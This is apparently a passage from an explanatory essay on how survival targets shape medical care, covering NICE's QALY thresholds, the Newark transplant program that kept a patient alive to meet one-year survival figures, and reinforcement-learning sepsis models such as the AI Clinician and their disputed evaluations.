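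Britain made the opposite choice. Cost per QALY is central to how the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. For years, NICE generally accepted treatments that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 for each additional QALY. In December 2025, the British government agreed to raise the range to £25,000 to £35,000. A treatment that costs £15,000 more than the alternative and adds half a QALY would cost £30,000 per additional QALY, which is the middle of the new range.

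NICE's committees use judgement when they apply the figure. Since 2022 they have multiplied the QALYs gained by 1.2 or 1.7 if a disease takes away a large share of the healthy life its patients could otherwise expect. They also consider the quality of the evidence and the duty not to discriminate. The multiplier helps severely ill patients as a group, but an added year with a disability still starts with a lower weight than an added year without one, which is the feature Harris objected to.

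Defenders of QALYs reply that a health service with a limited budget has to compare treatments, and that a published method is easier to challenge than an unstated judgment. They also point out that NICE usually compares treatments for the same group of patients, rather than ranking disabled and nondisabled people against each other. If quality of life were not counted, a drug that relieved a disabled person's pain without lengthening their life would appear to have no benefit.

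Using disabled people's own ratings would not fully solve the problem. If people who have adapted to paralysis rate their lives at 0.95, saving their lives counts for almost as much as saving anyone else's. But a cure for the paralysis would then add only 0.05 QALYs a year, although many of them might badly want it. A lower rating would give the cure more value, but would also make their lives count for less when deciding whom to save. A single number can't express both that a disability is worth curing and that a life with it is worth as much as any other.

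In the United States, the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review reports QALYs alongside an alternative measure that gives every added year of life the same weight, whatever the patient's disability. The measure still counts improvements in quality during the years the patient would have lived anyway. This answers the double jeopardy objection, but for RESCUEicp it would reproduce much of the survival-only result, because an added year in a vegetative state would count as much as an added year of full recovery.

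The objection is strongest when officials apply average weights to people who never agreed to them, and much weaker when patients set the weights for their own lives. If Mr A had rated life on machines at −0.5, his doctors could have used that number for him without implying anything about the worth of another ventilated patient's life. Helga Wanglie, by her husband's account, would have rated the same life well above zero, so doctors could not have used Mr A's number for her.

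## Hospitals and surgeons judged by death rates

For decades, regulators have judged some hospitals and surgeons by how many of their patients survive. They usually adjust for how ill the patients were beforehand, but give no weight to the condition of the survivors. The results provide a natural experiment in what people do when survival becomes a target.

### Darryl Young

Darryl Young, a Navy veteran and former truck driver, received a heart transplant at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey on September 21, 2018. He suffered brain damage and never woke up. The news organization ProPublica (2019) obtained recordings of the transplant team's meetings. In an April 2019 meeting, a cardiologist asked about Young, and Mark Zucker, who directed the heart and lung transplant programs, replied, "Need to keep him alive till June 30 at a minimum." June 30 was the date of the next federal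 report on transplant survival. Zucker also cautioned the staff against offering Young's family palliative care before September, a year after the operation.

One-year survival mattered because the agency that runs Medicare, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), had since 2007 compared each transplant program's rate with the rate it expected for that program. A program that fell too far short could face an audit and lose its Medicare funding. More than 20 programs had lost funding in the previous decade, and most of them closed.

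At a small transplant program, one more death could make an unlucky year look like evidence that the program is failing. Six of the 38 people who received hearts at Newark in 2018 died within a year, so survival was 84.2%, compared with a recent national figure of 91.5%. A seventh death would have lowered it to 81.6%. If every patient had the national chance of survival, a program of this size would have six or more deaths in about one year in ten by chance, but seven or more in only about one year in 25.

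Zucker told the team in May that the plan was "very, very unethical, immoral but unfortunately very practical", because the program could save nobody if it closed. The plan also cost the hospital money, because it could not bill insurers until Young left. Administrators kept asking why he was still there, but according to Zucker, the chief operating officer eventually agreed to house Young indefinitely "so that he doesn't become a mortality".

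Young had chosen his sister Andrea to decide for him if he could not. No one asked her about his future care until late July, and even then the doctor did not explain his prognosis or the option of a do-not-resuscitate order. She asked for standard care to continue for the time being. Weeks later she was considering such an order but was not ready to stop the ventilator. The recordings show doctors avoiding a conversation because they feared the answer, but they don't show that doctors treated Young against his family's wishes.

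ProPublica found signs of the same thinking in the care of at least three other patients. According to his chart, Yosry Awad, a heart recipient, would "remain hospitalized through 5/27 to hit his one year anniversary", although staff familiar with his case saw no medical need for him to stay. Awad was grateful for his care. The hospital replied that excerpts from long medical discussions could distort what the speakers meant.

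In December 2019, CMS found that the program had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", its most serious level of violation. ProPublica reported that the finding rested mainly on the hospital's failure to follow its own recommendations after surgical mishaps. But the inspectors also found that doctors had written "overall prognosis is poor" in a chart whose details matched Young's, with no evidence that anyone had told his family. The children of another heart recipient, Andrey Jurtschenko, told ProPublica that staff had at first rebuffed their request for a do-not-resuscitate order. The hospital disputed the "immediate jeopardy" label and said it had kept Young's family informed. State officials judged its changes sufficient to lift the label. Under those changes, the program's quality reviewers report to hospital management, not to the program's leaders.

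Zucker left the hospital after a year on administrative leave, according to ProPublica (2020). A source told ProPublica that the FBI was looking into possible fraud, but the bureau would neither confirm nor deny this. Young died on September 12, 2022. ProPublica reported that his sister later sued the hospital and members of his medical team for malpractice, alleging that very low blood pressure during surgery had caused the brain damage and that no one had asked Young about an advance directive. There appears to be no public report of a ruling or settlement.

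Weeks before the story broke, CMS had finalized a rule that removed outcome data from the conditions for continued Medicare funding. One-year survival rates remained public, so a low rate could still damage a program's reputation.

### Deaths after day 30

Many surgical measures count deaths within 30 days of the operation. If doctors keep patients alive to reach that mark and then withdraw treatment, deaths should jump soon afterward. To look for a jump, researchers calculate the hazard, the risk of dying on a given day among patients who have survived until then:

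h(t) = d(t) / n(t)

Here d(t) is the number of deaths on day t, and n(t) is the number of patients alive and under observation at the start of that day.

Maxwell, Wong and colleagues (2014) tracked the daily risk of death after major heart surgery in 595,089 American hospital admissions between 2005 and 2009. The pattern changed on day 6, which plausibly separates routine recoveries from complicated ones, and again on day 30. The researchers saw no clear biological reason for the abrupt rise in risk around day 30, and suggested that doctors might be responding to the use of 30-day mortality as a measure.

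Their estimate of when the rise began is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from day 20 to day 35. A rise that began on day 20 could hardly come from doctors waiting for day 30. The records also cover only deaths in the hospital. If many of the healthier patients leave after about a month, n(t) shrinks and the hazard rises even if no doctor has postponed a death.

Later studies found no jump. In 2017, Hua and colleagues found none among heart bypass patients in Massachusetts and New York, which both publish death rates. In *Using a National Representative Sample* (2019), Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues compared death rates on days 26 to 30 with those on days 31 to 35 for 1,725,291 surgical admissions at 158 hospitals. They found no significant increase at any hospital.

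That result is weaker than it looks. Because they were testing 158 hospitals, Qiu and colleagues set a strict significance threshold, a p-value of 0.00029. They appear to have compared five daily rates with five others using a rank-based test. Even if all five later rates were higher than all five earlier ones, such a test would give a p-value of about 0.008, because 2 of the 252 possible orderings separate the two groups completely, one in each direction. If they ran the test this way, no hospital could have reached the threshold. The survival curve for all the hospitals together also showed no sudden drop around day 30, but they judged this by eye, and a few postponed deaths would not be visible among so many patients.

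The reward for waiting also depends on which deaths a measure counts:

| Measure | Deaths it misses | How to improve the figure without helping patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the hospital | Deaths after discharge | Discharge dying patients sooner |
| Deaths anywhere within 30 days | Deaths from day 31 | Continue treatment until day 31 |
| Deaths before discharge, plus deaths elsewhere within 30 days | Deaths after discharge from day 31 | Transfer the patient and continue treatment until day 31 |
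| Deaths within a year of a transplant | Deaths after a year | Continue treatment for a year |

The Society of Thoracic Surgeons uses the definition in the third row for heart bypass surgery. In *Appeals on CABG Surgery Measures* (Winkler, Lyzenga and colleagues, 2015), the society argues that its surgeons gain nothing by withdrawing treatment on day 31, because a death in the hospital counts whenever it happens. A patient who moves to a long-term care facility and dies there on day 32 would still not be counted.

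### Surgeons who won't stop

The society was answering doctors who wanted the National Quality Forum, an American body that endorses quality measures, to reconsider two measures of death after bypass surgery. Rebecca Aslakson of Johns Hopkins wrote in the forum's *Measure 2558 Appeals Letters* that surgical staff had told palliative care colleagues to "not come until 30 days after surgery". Her account is secondhand and doesn't show how often this happens. Margaret Schwarze, a surgeon at the University of Wisconsin, wrote that her group's data showed that surgeons who worried about their performance figures were more likely to refuse to withdraw treatment before day 30.

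The survey that accompanied Schwarze's letter doesn't support that claim, which may be based on a companion survey from 2013. In 2010, Schwarze and three colleagues asked vascular, heart and brain surgeons about an imaginary patient who has a stroke during a high-risk operation and needs a ventilator. On the seventh day, the patient and family ask the surgeon to stop treatment. Of the 912 surgeons who replied, 63% said they would be unlikely to do so. Concern about performance measures was about as common among surgeons who would withdraw treatment (25%) as among those who would not (27%).

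Guilt seems to have mattered more. The researchers randomly varied whether the surgeon had caused the stroke and whether the operation was an emergency. When the surgeon had made a mistake in a planned operation, 29% of surgeons would have withdrawn treatment, compared with 45% when the stroke was not clearly the surgeon's fault and the operation was an emergency. Surgeons who would not withdraw treatment were also more optimistic about the patient's future and more likely to doubt that the patient could predict its value. That doubt is reasonable, because people adapt to disability in ways they don't expect, but it would justify overriding almost any patient who refuses treatment after a stroke.

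The survey can't rule out that performance measures influence surgeons, who may be unaware of the effect or unwilling to admit it. It does show that many surgeons would keep treating a patient who had asked them to stop, even when no deadline was near. A rise in deaths a month after surgery could come partly from surgeons who take that long to accept that an operation has failed.

The forum's surgery committee co-chairs continued to support both measures. CMS, which had developed one of them, argued that hospitals did not routinely collect patients' own reports of their outcomes, so measuring deaths was better than not measuring them. Schwarze and others have proposed also reporting deaths at 60 days and six months. A later cutoff would be harder to wait out, but it might not change which hospitals look good. In *Use of 90-day mortality does not change assessment of hospital quality*, Mittel,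 Kim and colleagues (2022) found that it did not for bypass surgery in New York.

### Turning high-risk patients away

Surgeons can also lower their death rates by refusing the patients most likely to die. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people need an operation. Surgery would kill 2% of the first 900 and 20% of the other 100, but 40% of those 100 would die without the operation. A surgeon who operates on everyone loses 38 patients, a death rate of 3.8%. A surgeon who refuses the 100 has a death rate of only 2%, but 58 people die, 18 from surgery and 40 without it.

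Risk adjustment is meant to prevent this by comparing actual deaths with the number a statistical model predicts. If the model correctly assigns the 100 sicker patients a 20% risk, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths is 1 whether the surgeon accepts or refuses them. But if the model leaves out their frailty and assigns them a 10% risk, it predicts only 28 deaths instead of 38. The surgeon who operates on everyone then has a ratio of 38/28, or 1.36, and looks worse than average. The incentive to refuse patients comes from risks that the surgeon can see but the model leaves out.

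New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after bypass surgery in the early 1990s. David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite studied the effects in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They used Medicare records of older heart attack patients, including those who never had surgery, so patients whom surgeons refused still counted. After publication, bypass operations in the two states shifted toward healthier patients, and outcomes worsened for sicker patients. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, which also reviews later research, puts the rise in average mortality at 0.45 percentage points on a base of 33% and calls the evidence statistically marginal.

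Other research points to the same kind of avoidance. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* cites findings that doctors in states that publish results are less likely to reopen a blocked artery in patients whose hearts can no longer pump enough blood after a heart attack. Many of these patients die whatever doctors do, so treating them can raise a hospital's published death rate.

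When a surgeon refuses a high-risk patient, the patient may benefit by going to someone more skilled. *Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1* (Shahian, 2017) recounts that Ernest Codman, an American surgeon who campaigned a century ago for hospitals to track their results, thought the most skilled surgeons should take the most dangerous cases. Dranove and his co-authors found that patients and hospitals were better matched after death rates were published, but concluded that, at least in the short run, the harm outweighed this benefit.

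Of the 22 studies of mortality in the review, 12 found that public reporting lowered deaths, seven found no significant effect, two had mixed results, and only the study by Dranove and his co-authors found that it raised them. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (2006) found that patients who chose a hospital or surgeon among the top performers had about half the risk of dying of those who chose one from the bottom quarter. Few patients seem to have used the reports to choose, since good results did not bring hospitals or surgeons more patients. But the surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely to retire or leave practice after each report.

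Cardiovascular Business' *ATS*, a report from a medical conference, describes a 26.5% fall in deaths after bypass surgery in California between 2003 and 2006, while the mix of patients stayed similar. But the number of operations also fell by 27%, and comparing two years can't separate the effect of reporting from other improvements in care. In a more informative comparison, Shahian, Torchiana and colleagues (2019) found that the odds of death were about a fifth lower in Massachusetts, which had required all its nonfederal heart surgery programs to report results since 2002, than in the rest of the country. They considered the evidence on avoidance of high-risk patients inconclusive.

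### Deaths that don't count

A hospital that respects refusals of treatment can look worse on death rates than one that ignores them. A study of emergency surgery in older Americans matched patients who had do-not-resuscitate orders with similar patients who did not. Both groups had serious complications about equally often, but 36.9% of those with orders died within 30 days, compared with 22.3% of the others. Patients with orders were less likely to have another operation and more likely to die after a complication. The researchers suggested that many had declined further aggressive treatment. Judging surgeons by death rates would hold those patients' choices against them.

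Some measures try to correct for this. Several of Medicare's 30-day measures exclude patients who were in hospice care, which focuses on comfort near the end of life, before admission or on their first day. Other measures treat a do-not-resuscitate order as a risk factor, which raises the number of expected deaths. With a first-day cutoff for the hospice exclusion, the death of a patient who chooses comfort care on day five still counts against the hospital. But extending the exclusion to the whole stay would let a hospital keep the death of a patient after a botched operation out of its figures by moving the patient to hospice once death was near.

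An adjustment in England's Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio can distort the figures. The ratio divides a hospital's deaths by the number expected, and that number is higher for patients whose records mention palliative care. Suppose a hospital has 100 deaths and 100 expected deaths. If it adds a palliative care code to 30 more records, and each code raises that patient's expected risk from 20% to 60%, expected deaths rise to 112. The ratio falls from 1 to 0.89, even though no patient has lived longer.

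The share of British deaths with palliative care codes rose steeply between 2006 and 2013, which Qiu and colleagues cite as evidence of manipulation. Some of the rise may instead reflect better palliative care or more complete records. A newer English measure, the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator, does not adjust for palliative care. This removes the incentive to add codes but again penalizes hospitals that care for many dying people.

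Hospitals can also improve their figures by changing where patients die. The review of public reporting describes a study by Baker and colleagues in which, after death rates were published, deaths in the hospital fell and deaths soon after discharge rose for most conditions. Over the full 30 days, deaths fell for some diseases and rose for stroke. Counting only hospital deaths would have missed the increases.

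### Comparing a hospital with a trained program

Young's medical record alone would not have explained why he was still alive. It would have shown that he was on a ventilator at night and that his sister had asked for standard care, and a national database would have counted him as a one-year survivor. Only the recordings revealed the motive, and they cover a few patients at one hospital in an unusually bad year. Death rates cover millions of patients, but the same rise after day 30 could come from concern about a target, a surgeon's guilt, or a family that needed a month to decide. To estimate how often targets prolong treatment, researchers would need to know when someone first proposed stopping, who objected and why.

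Like the Newark team, a program rewarded only for survival gets the same score whether or not a patient wakes up. If the reward depends on the patient being alive at 90 days, what happens on day 91 doesn't affect it. Designers face the same problem with exclusions when the training data omits patients whose doctors withdrew treatment.

The pressure on the Newark team, however, came from a threshold. Zucker was worried about a seventh death, and might have offered Young's family palliative care in a year with only two deaths. A model trained on individual survival would favor prolonging life just as strongly for every patient, regardless of how many had died that year. Protecting a career or a transplant program would not be a factor, nor would any motive for hiding a prognosis from a family. The model could recommend more treatment for someone like Young simply because similar patients in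 past records lived longer when they received more treatment.

The Newark doctors also had goals besides the survival rate. They called their own plan unethical, a surgeon on the team hoped they would never have to discuss such a choice again, and employees took the story to a reporter. A program rewarded only for survival has no competing goal, so any objection has to come from the people who read its advice. They can refuse to follow it if they recognize that it aims only to keep the patient alive and doesn't account for what the patient would want.

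## Treatment advice trained to maximize survival

The best-known program with survival as its only goal is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors for sepsis, an infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) estimated that the program's advice was on average reliably better than the treatment doctors had given. Other researchers disputed the estimate within months. By March 2019, well over a dozen papers had used the same sepsis data to develop similar programs.

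Fluid and vasopressors both raise blood pressure, but too much fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can cut off blood to the organs. Guidelines gave doctors little advice on how to balance the two, and practice varied widely.

### How the AI Clinician learned

The researchers built the program in six steps:

1. They took the records of 17,083 admissions for sepsis at one Boston hospital and divided up to 72 hours of each into four-hour periods.
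2. They described the patient in each period with 48 measurements, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and used an algorithm to sort similar descriptions into 750 states.
3. They divided fluid doses into five levels, including none, and did the same for vasopressors, which gave 25 combinations.
4. They counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after receiving each combination, leaving out moves they had seen fewer than five times.
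5. They gave the program +100 points at the end of a survivor's record, −100 at the end of the record of a patient who died, and nothing in between.
6. They used a method called policy iteration to find the best combination for each state.

Policy iteration starts with a random policy. The computer works out the value of every state under that policy, then switches each state to whichever combination now has the highest value. It repeats both operations until no switch would improve the result. The value of a combination is

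Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s′) + γV(s′)]

Here T is the share of past patients who moved from state s to state s′ after combination a, R is the reward for reaching s′, and V is the value of being there. As an invented example, suppose 30% of patients given a certain combination survive to the end of their record, 10% die, and 60% move to a state worth 50 points. The researchers chose a discount factor γ of 0.99, so the combination is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 + 0.6 × 0.99 × 50, or about 50 points.

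For patients who will die whatever the dose, the discount factor gives the highest score to the dose that delays death longest. A death in the first period scores −100, but a death in the 18th, at the end of 72 hours, scores only about −84. The 16 points gained by a delay of three days equal the gain from raising the chance of survival by eight percentage points. The researchers chose 0.99 so that late deaths would count almost as much as early ones, and over a few hours the effect is tiny. But a discount factor of 1 would have removed the reward for prolonging the process of dying.

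The researchers tested the finished policy on the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units. They estimated its value at 84.5 points, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have given them 30%. Death rates were lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the policy's advice, although differences in how sick patients were could produce the same pattern.

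### The patients left out of the training data

Before training, Komorowski and colleagues removed patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment. They explained that doctors treating these patients were no longer trying to maximize survival, so their decisions would have led to "spurious actions" in the program's policy. The records did not label these patients reliably, so the researchers used a rule. They removed a patient who met all three of these conditions:

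- The patient died within 24 hours of the end of the data collection period.
- The patient had received vasopressors at some point.
- The vasopressors had stopped by the end of the data collection period.

The technical reason is sound. When a family and a medical team agree to let a patient die and a nurse turns off the vasopressors, the record contains a very sick patient, a dose of zero and a death. A program that counted the zero dose as an attempt to save the patient would learn something false about how doctors treat shock.

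But the rule would miss many withdrawals, such as that of a patient who never needed vasopressors and died after doctors removed the breathing tube. It would also miss Mr A, because the Boston records ran only until 48 hours after the estimated start of sepsis, and his doctors withdrew treatment after the tenth day. He would remain in the data as an ordinary death, and the 100-point penalty would count against the doses he received in the first two days. The rule could also wrongly remove a patient who had recovered enough to come off vasopressors and then died suddenly.

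Patients who accept some treatment but refuse more create a different problem. If a patient agrees to a low dose of vasopressor but no increase, and dies while still receiving it, the rule keeps that patient in the data. The record then shows a low dose followed by a death, with no sign that the patient had set the limit. Enough such records would make low doses look more dangerous than they are and lead the program to recommend higher ones.

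Excluding patients whose treatment was withdrawn can also make aggressive treatment look more successful. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 patients in the same clinical state receive a high dose. Forty survive, 40 die despite full treatment, and 20 die after doctors withdraw it. Survival is 40% among all 100 patients, but 50% if those 20 are excluded. If doctors had continued treating everyone, between 40% and 60% would have survived. Doctors usually withdraw treatment from the patients with the worst prospects, so survival would probably have been below 50%. The program would therefore overestimate what a high dose can achieve for the sickest patients, whose families are the most likely to be discussing whether to stop treatment.

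The exclusion resembles the hospice exclusions in hospital death rates, except that doctors would use the resulting program to treat new patients. By the researchers' own reasoning, the program's advice applies only to patients whose treatment still aims at survival, but nothing in the program enforces that limit. None of the 48 measurements records what the patient wants, so two patients with the same blood pressure and laboratory results get the same recommendation even if one has asked for comfort care. The program can come closest to stopping treatment by recommending no fluid and no vasopressor, and it would do so only if that option gave the patient the best score for survival.

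Critics complained that the program got no reward for keeping blood pressure in a safe range. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that they had chosen survival to 90 days as the goal because it "is what matters to patients". They cited trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels had worsened survival. This is a good argument for choosing survival over blood pressure as a goal, but it doesn't address patients like Mr A, for whom surviving mattered less than the condition they survived in.

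The danger is limited because the program advises on only two drugs, during the first days of sepsis. The patient's prospects are often unclear then, and many people who dread long dependence on machines would still accept a few days of treatment. The danger grows if doctors keep following the program's advice later, after the patient's goals have changed.

### What a value of 84.5 would mean

The points can be converted into death rates. If a share d of patients die and there is no discounting, the average score is

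100(1 − d) − 100d = 100(1 − 2d)

In the test hospitals, 16.4% of patients died, which gives a score of 67 before discounting. According to the 2019 reply, the Boston records lasted an average of 14.42 periods, and discounting by 0.99 per period over that length multiplies the score by about 0.865. If the test records were about as long, the doctors' score should have been about 58, which is close to the reported 56.9.

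The same conversion makes the program's score hard to believe. Without discounting, 84.5 points would mean that 7.8% of patients died, less than half the actual rate. With discounting, a policy that saved everyone would score only about 87, so 84.5 would mean that about 1% died. Komorowski and colleagues noted in 2018 that 10 to 15 years of attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed to reduce deaths. A better balance of two old treatments might save some lives, but it is very unlikely to save half or nearly all of the patients who now die.

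The researchers trained 500 versions of the program, chose the one with the best cautious estimate on Boston patients it had not seen, and then tested it at other hospitals. This protects against choosing a version that was merely lucky in Boston, but not against a flaw in the estimation method, because they used the same method at both stages.

### The dispute over the evaluation

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) began *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* with a result in the original article that they found absurd. The original researchers had also estimated the value of giving nobody any fluid or vasopressor, and in most of the 500 versions this policy scored higher than the doctors.

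Jeter and colleagues blamed the method of evaluation, called weighted importance sampling. It estimates how a new policy would perform by giving more weight to past patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. For each patient, the weight is the product, over all periods, of

(probability that the new policy chooses the dose given) / (probability that doctors choose it)

For this test, the AI Clinician chose its recommended combination 99% of the time and split the remaining 1% among the other 24. If the split was equal, a single disagreement between the doctor and the program would make a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller, other things being equal. If doctors made the recommended choice half of the time, independently in each of 14 periods, only about one patient in 16,000 would have no disagreements, or about five of the 79,073.

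In practice, agreement is not independent from one period to the next. Doctors treating a stable patient who needs no drugs may match the advice throughout, while doctors who keep changing a deteriorating patient's doses almost never will. The estimate can therefore depend heavily on patients who were going to survive anyway. Jeter and colleagues argued that the program could look good by differing from doctors in the hardest cases, because those deaths would then hardly count against it. It might even learn to avoid treating very sick patients.

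They built their own version using data from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. It recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for much of a 15-hour period. A reward for survival can therefore lead to too little treatment as well as too much, if the program misidentifies what keeps people alive.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that a zero-drug policy scores well because the method discards every patient who received a drug, leaving the healthiest. They argued that this bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, since it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different program, a smaller group of patients and a single hand-picked example. That patient's doctors had tolerated a very low blood pressure for more than ten hours, which suggested that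 something outside the data explained the case. A decision to limit treatment is one possibility, though neither group mentioned it.

The reply shows convincingly that the AI Clinician does not simply recommend doing nothing, but not that the patients who dominated its estimated score resembled the others. The researchers acknowledged that the method can be biased and described the program as "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. Both sides agreed that only testing in real patients could show whether the advice was good.

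No one has run that test, but a large trial that did not involve an AI has since tested the general direction of the advice. In ARISE FLUIDS, Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,000 emergency patients with septic shock to less fluid and earlier vasopressors, or to more fluid and later vasopressors. In the first 24 hours, the early-vasopressor group received about 1.1 liters less fluid, and 86.5% of them received vasopressors, compared with 67.6% of the other group.

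The two groups did equally well, each spending a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of the hospital. By day 90, 16.4% of the early vasopressor group and 14.4% of the other group had died, a ratio of 1.14 (0.85 to 1.54). That range excludes the halving of deaths that the AI Clinician's score implied. The AI Clinician adjusts its doses to each patient, so it could still help some people even if making the same change for everyone does not. But the trial does not support the idea that doctors were losing many patients by giving too much fluid and starting vasopressors too late.

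The trial's main outcome also differs usefully from survival, because a patient who spends all 90 days in the hospital scores zero, as does one who dies by day 90. Keeping someone like Darryl Young on a hospital ward until a deadline would not raise the score. The outcome is still crude, because it counts a day in a nursing home as a day out of the hospital. Peake and colleagues therefore also counted days at home, excluding time in a nursing home unless the patient had lived there before. If Mr A had survived and moved quickly to a nursing home, he would have scored well on the first measure and zero on the second. Like the AI Clinician's designers, the trial's researchers excluded patients with limits on their care.

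### States from which no treatment can save the patient

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of records to look for treatments to avoid. Their paper, *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, defined a medical dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. In MIT EECS's *Machine-learning system flags remedies that might do more harm than good*, Killian compared it to driving down a dead-end street. A patient can enter a medical dead-end long before death, just as a driver can enter a dead-end street long before reaching its end.

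To find these states, the researchers trained one network with a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. Its best possible total, multiplied by −1, is the lowest probability of death that any later sequence of treatments can achieve:

minimum probability of death = −Q(s, a)

A patient's state is a dead-end if death is certain whichever available treatment is chosen. The researchers proved that a policy can limit the danger by capping how often it chooses a treatment at the patient's best chance of survival afterward. If a treatment leaves at most a 20% chance, the policy should choose it no more than 20% of the time. They trained a second network only on recoveries to check the first.

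The concept of a dead-end used by Fatemi and colleagues comes very close to a numerical definition of futility. Schneiderman, Jecker and Jonsen asked whether one treatment had failed in the last 100 cases, while Fatemi and colleagues asked whether every available treatment would fail, which is a stricter test. In principle, their test also removes the need to choose a cut-off, because the probability of death in a true dead-end is exactly 1.

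In practice, the method still needed a cut-off, because a network trained on limited data cannot establish that a probability is exactly 1. The researchers looked for the thresholds that best separated survivors from patients who died. They raised a red flag when the first network's median estimate of the risk of death across the 25 treatments was above 25% and the second network's median estimate of the chance of recovery was below 75%. A more sensitive yellow flag used 15% and 85%. A red flag falls far short of proof that no treatment can help, although the networks' outputs are not exact probabilities, so a score of 25% need not mean that one patient in four will die.

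They tested the flags on 2,660 patients who survived and 282 who died. Red flags that lasted more than eight hours appeared in 32.6% of those who died and 0.5% of survivors. That is about 92 patients who died and 13 who survived, so about one in eight patients with a lasting red flag survived.

The earliest warnings were much less reliable. The researchers reported that 2.7% of the patients who died had entered a dead-end up to 48 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. In the test group, those rates amount to about eight patients who died and five who survived. A team that stopped treating all 13 because of the flag would have let five people die who left intensive care alive.

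Even a perfect flag would not show that a patient was beyond saving, because "whatever treatment follows" covers only 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. Surgery to remove the source of an infection, or a different antibiotic, might save a patient whom no dose of those two could. As with the 100-case rule, the records also contain little evidence of what continued treatment would have achieved where doctors gave up early.

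Fatemi and colleagues' definition of death made this problem worse. They used the last record of a patient who did not survive, which they said included cases in which staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. A state in which people often choose comfort care could therefore look like one that nobody can survive. The researchers also cited a doctor's note about moving a patient to "comfort measures only" as confirmation that dead-ends exist. Such a note shows that somebody had raised the possibility of stopping treatment, which could reflect a hopeless prognosis, the patient's wishes or both.

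The AI Clinician's designers and Fatemi and colleagues made opposite choices about whether to exclude patients whose doctors withdrew treatment. Leaving these patients out can make continued treatment look more effective than it is, while counting their deaths like any others can make patients' conditions look more hopeless than they were. A better data set would record when and why doctors withdrew treatment, so that researchers could estimate what might have happened if treatment had continued and test how much their results depend on that estimate.

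In training the networks, discharge from intensive care counted as recovery, so a patient who left and then spent years unconscious on a ventilator would have been a success. A search for dead-ends therefore covers quantitative but not qualitative futility, and it would never have identified Helga Wanglie's treatment as futile, because she could leave intensive care alive.

In the records of patients who died, the program judged more than 12% of treatments harmful 24 hours before death. The researchers intended the flags to prompt doctors to act sooner or to avoid a harmful treatment. They warned that no one should use the flags alone to deny a patient treatment. The warning is necessary because a busy team could easily read "dead-end" as advice to stop treatment.

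### A narrower question about vasopressin

More recent work has focused on a single decision. Doctors usually start treating septic shock with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may later add another, vasopressin, but they disagree about when. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They trained it on the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

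The program recommended vasopressin for 87% of the patients in the outside hospitals, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin while patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. When doctors' decisions matched the program's, the odds of dying in the hospital were about a fifth lower (odds ratio 0.81, 0.73 to 0.91), after the researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure.

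OVISS used a reward based on more than survival. The program lost points for a death in the hospital and could gain them for improvements in blood pressure, organ function, blood lactate (which rises when tissues lack oxygen) and the dose of norepinephrine. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, report that it lost 20 points for a death and gained one for a reduction in norepinephrine. They warn that many small rewards could add up to more than the penalty for death. If the penalty came at hour 100, discounting by a factor of 0.99 an hour would shrink it to about seven points, less than the program would gain from eight hourly reductions in norepinephrine at the start of treatment.

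Vasopressin raises blood pressure, which lets doctors lower the norepinephrine dose. The program could therefore earn points by starting vasopressin even if the patient's chance of survival stayed the same. This may help explain why it recommended the drug for almost everyone.

The link with lower mortality was no longer statistically significant when the researchers weighted every part of the reward equally, or when they used two-hour periods instead of one-hour ones. They calculated that an unmeasured factor could explain the whole result if it made following the program's advice and dying each about 46% more or less likely, in the right combination. The program had no data on two possible factors, the source of the infection and how quickly doctors controlled it. Murray and colleagues point out that earlier randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, taken together, found at most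 a small effect on deaths, with a ratio of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04).

In other respects OVISS was more thorough than its predecessors. It covered far more hospitals than the AI Clinician's training data, and the researchers ran two tests designed to produce a false result if their method was badly biased; neither did. They also acknowledged that they had no data on survivors' mental or physical condition. Adding intermediate rewards had made the program's goal more detailed, but the rewards all measured whether the patient's body was getting through the crisis, not what the patient's life was like afterward.

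### A trial of early vasopressin

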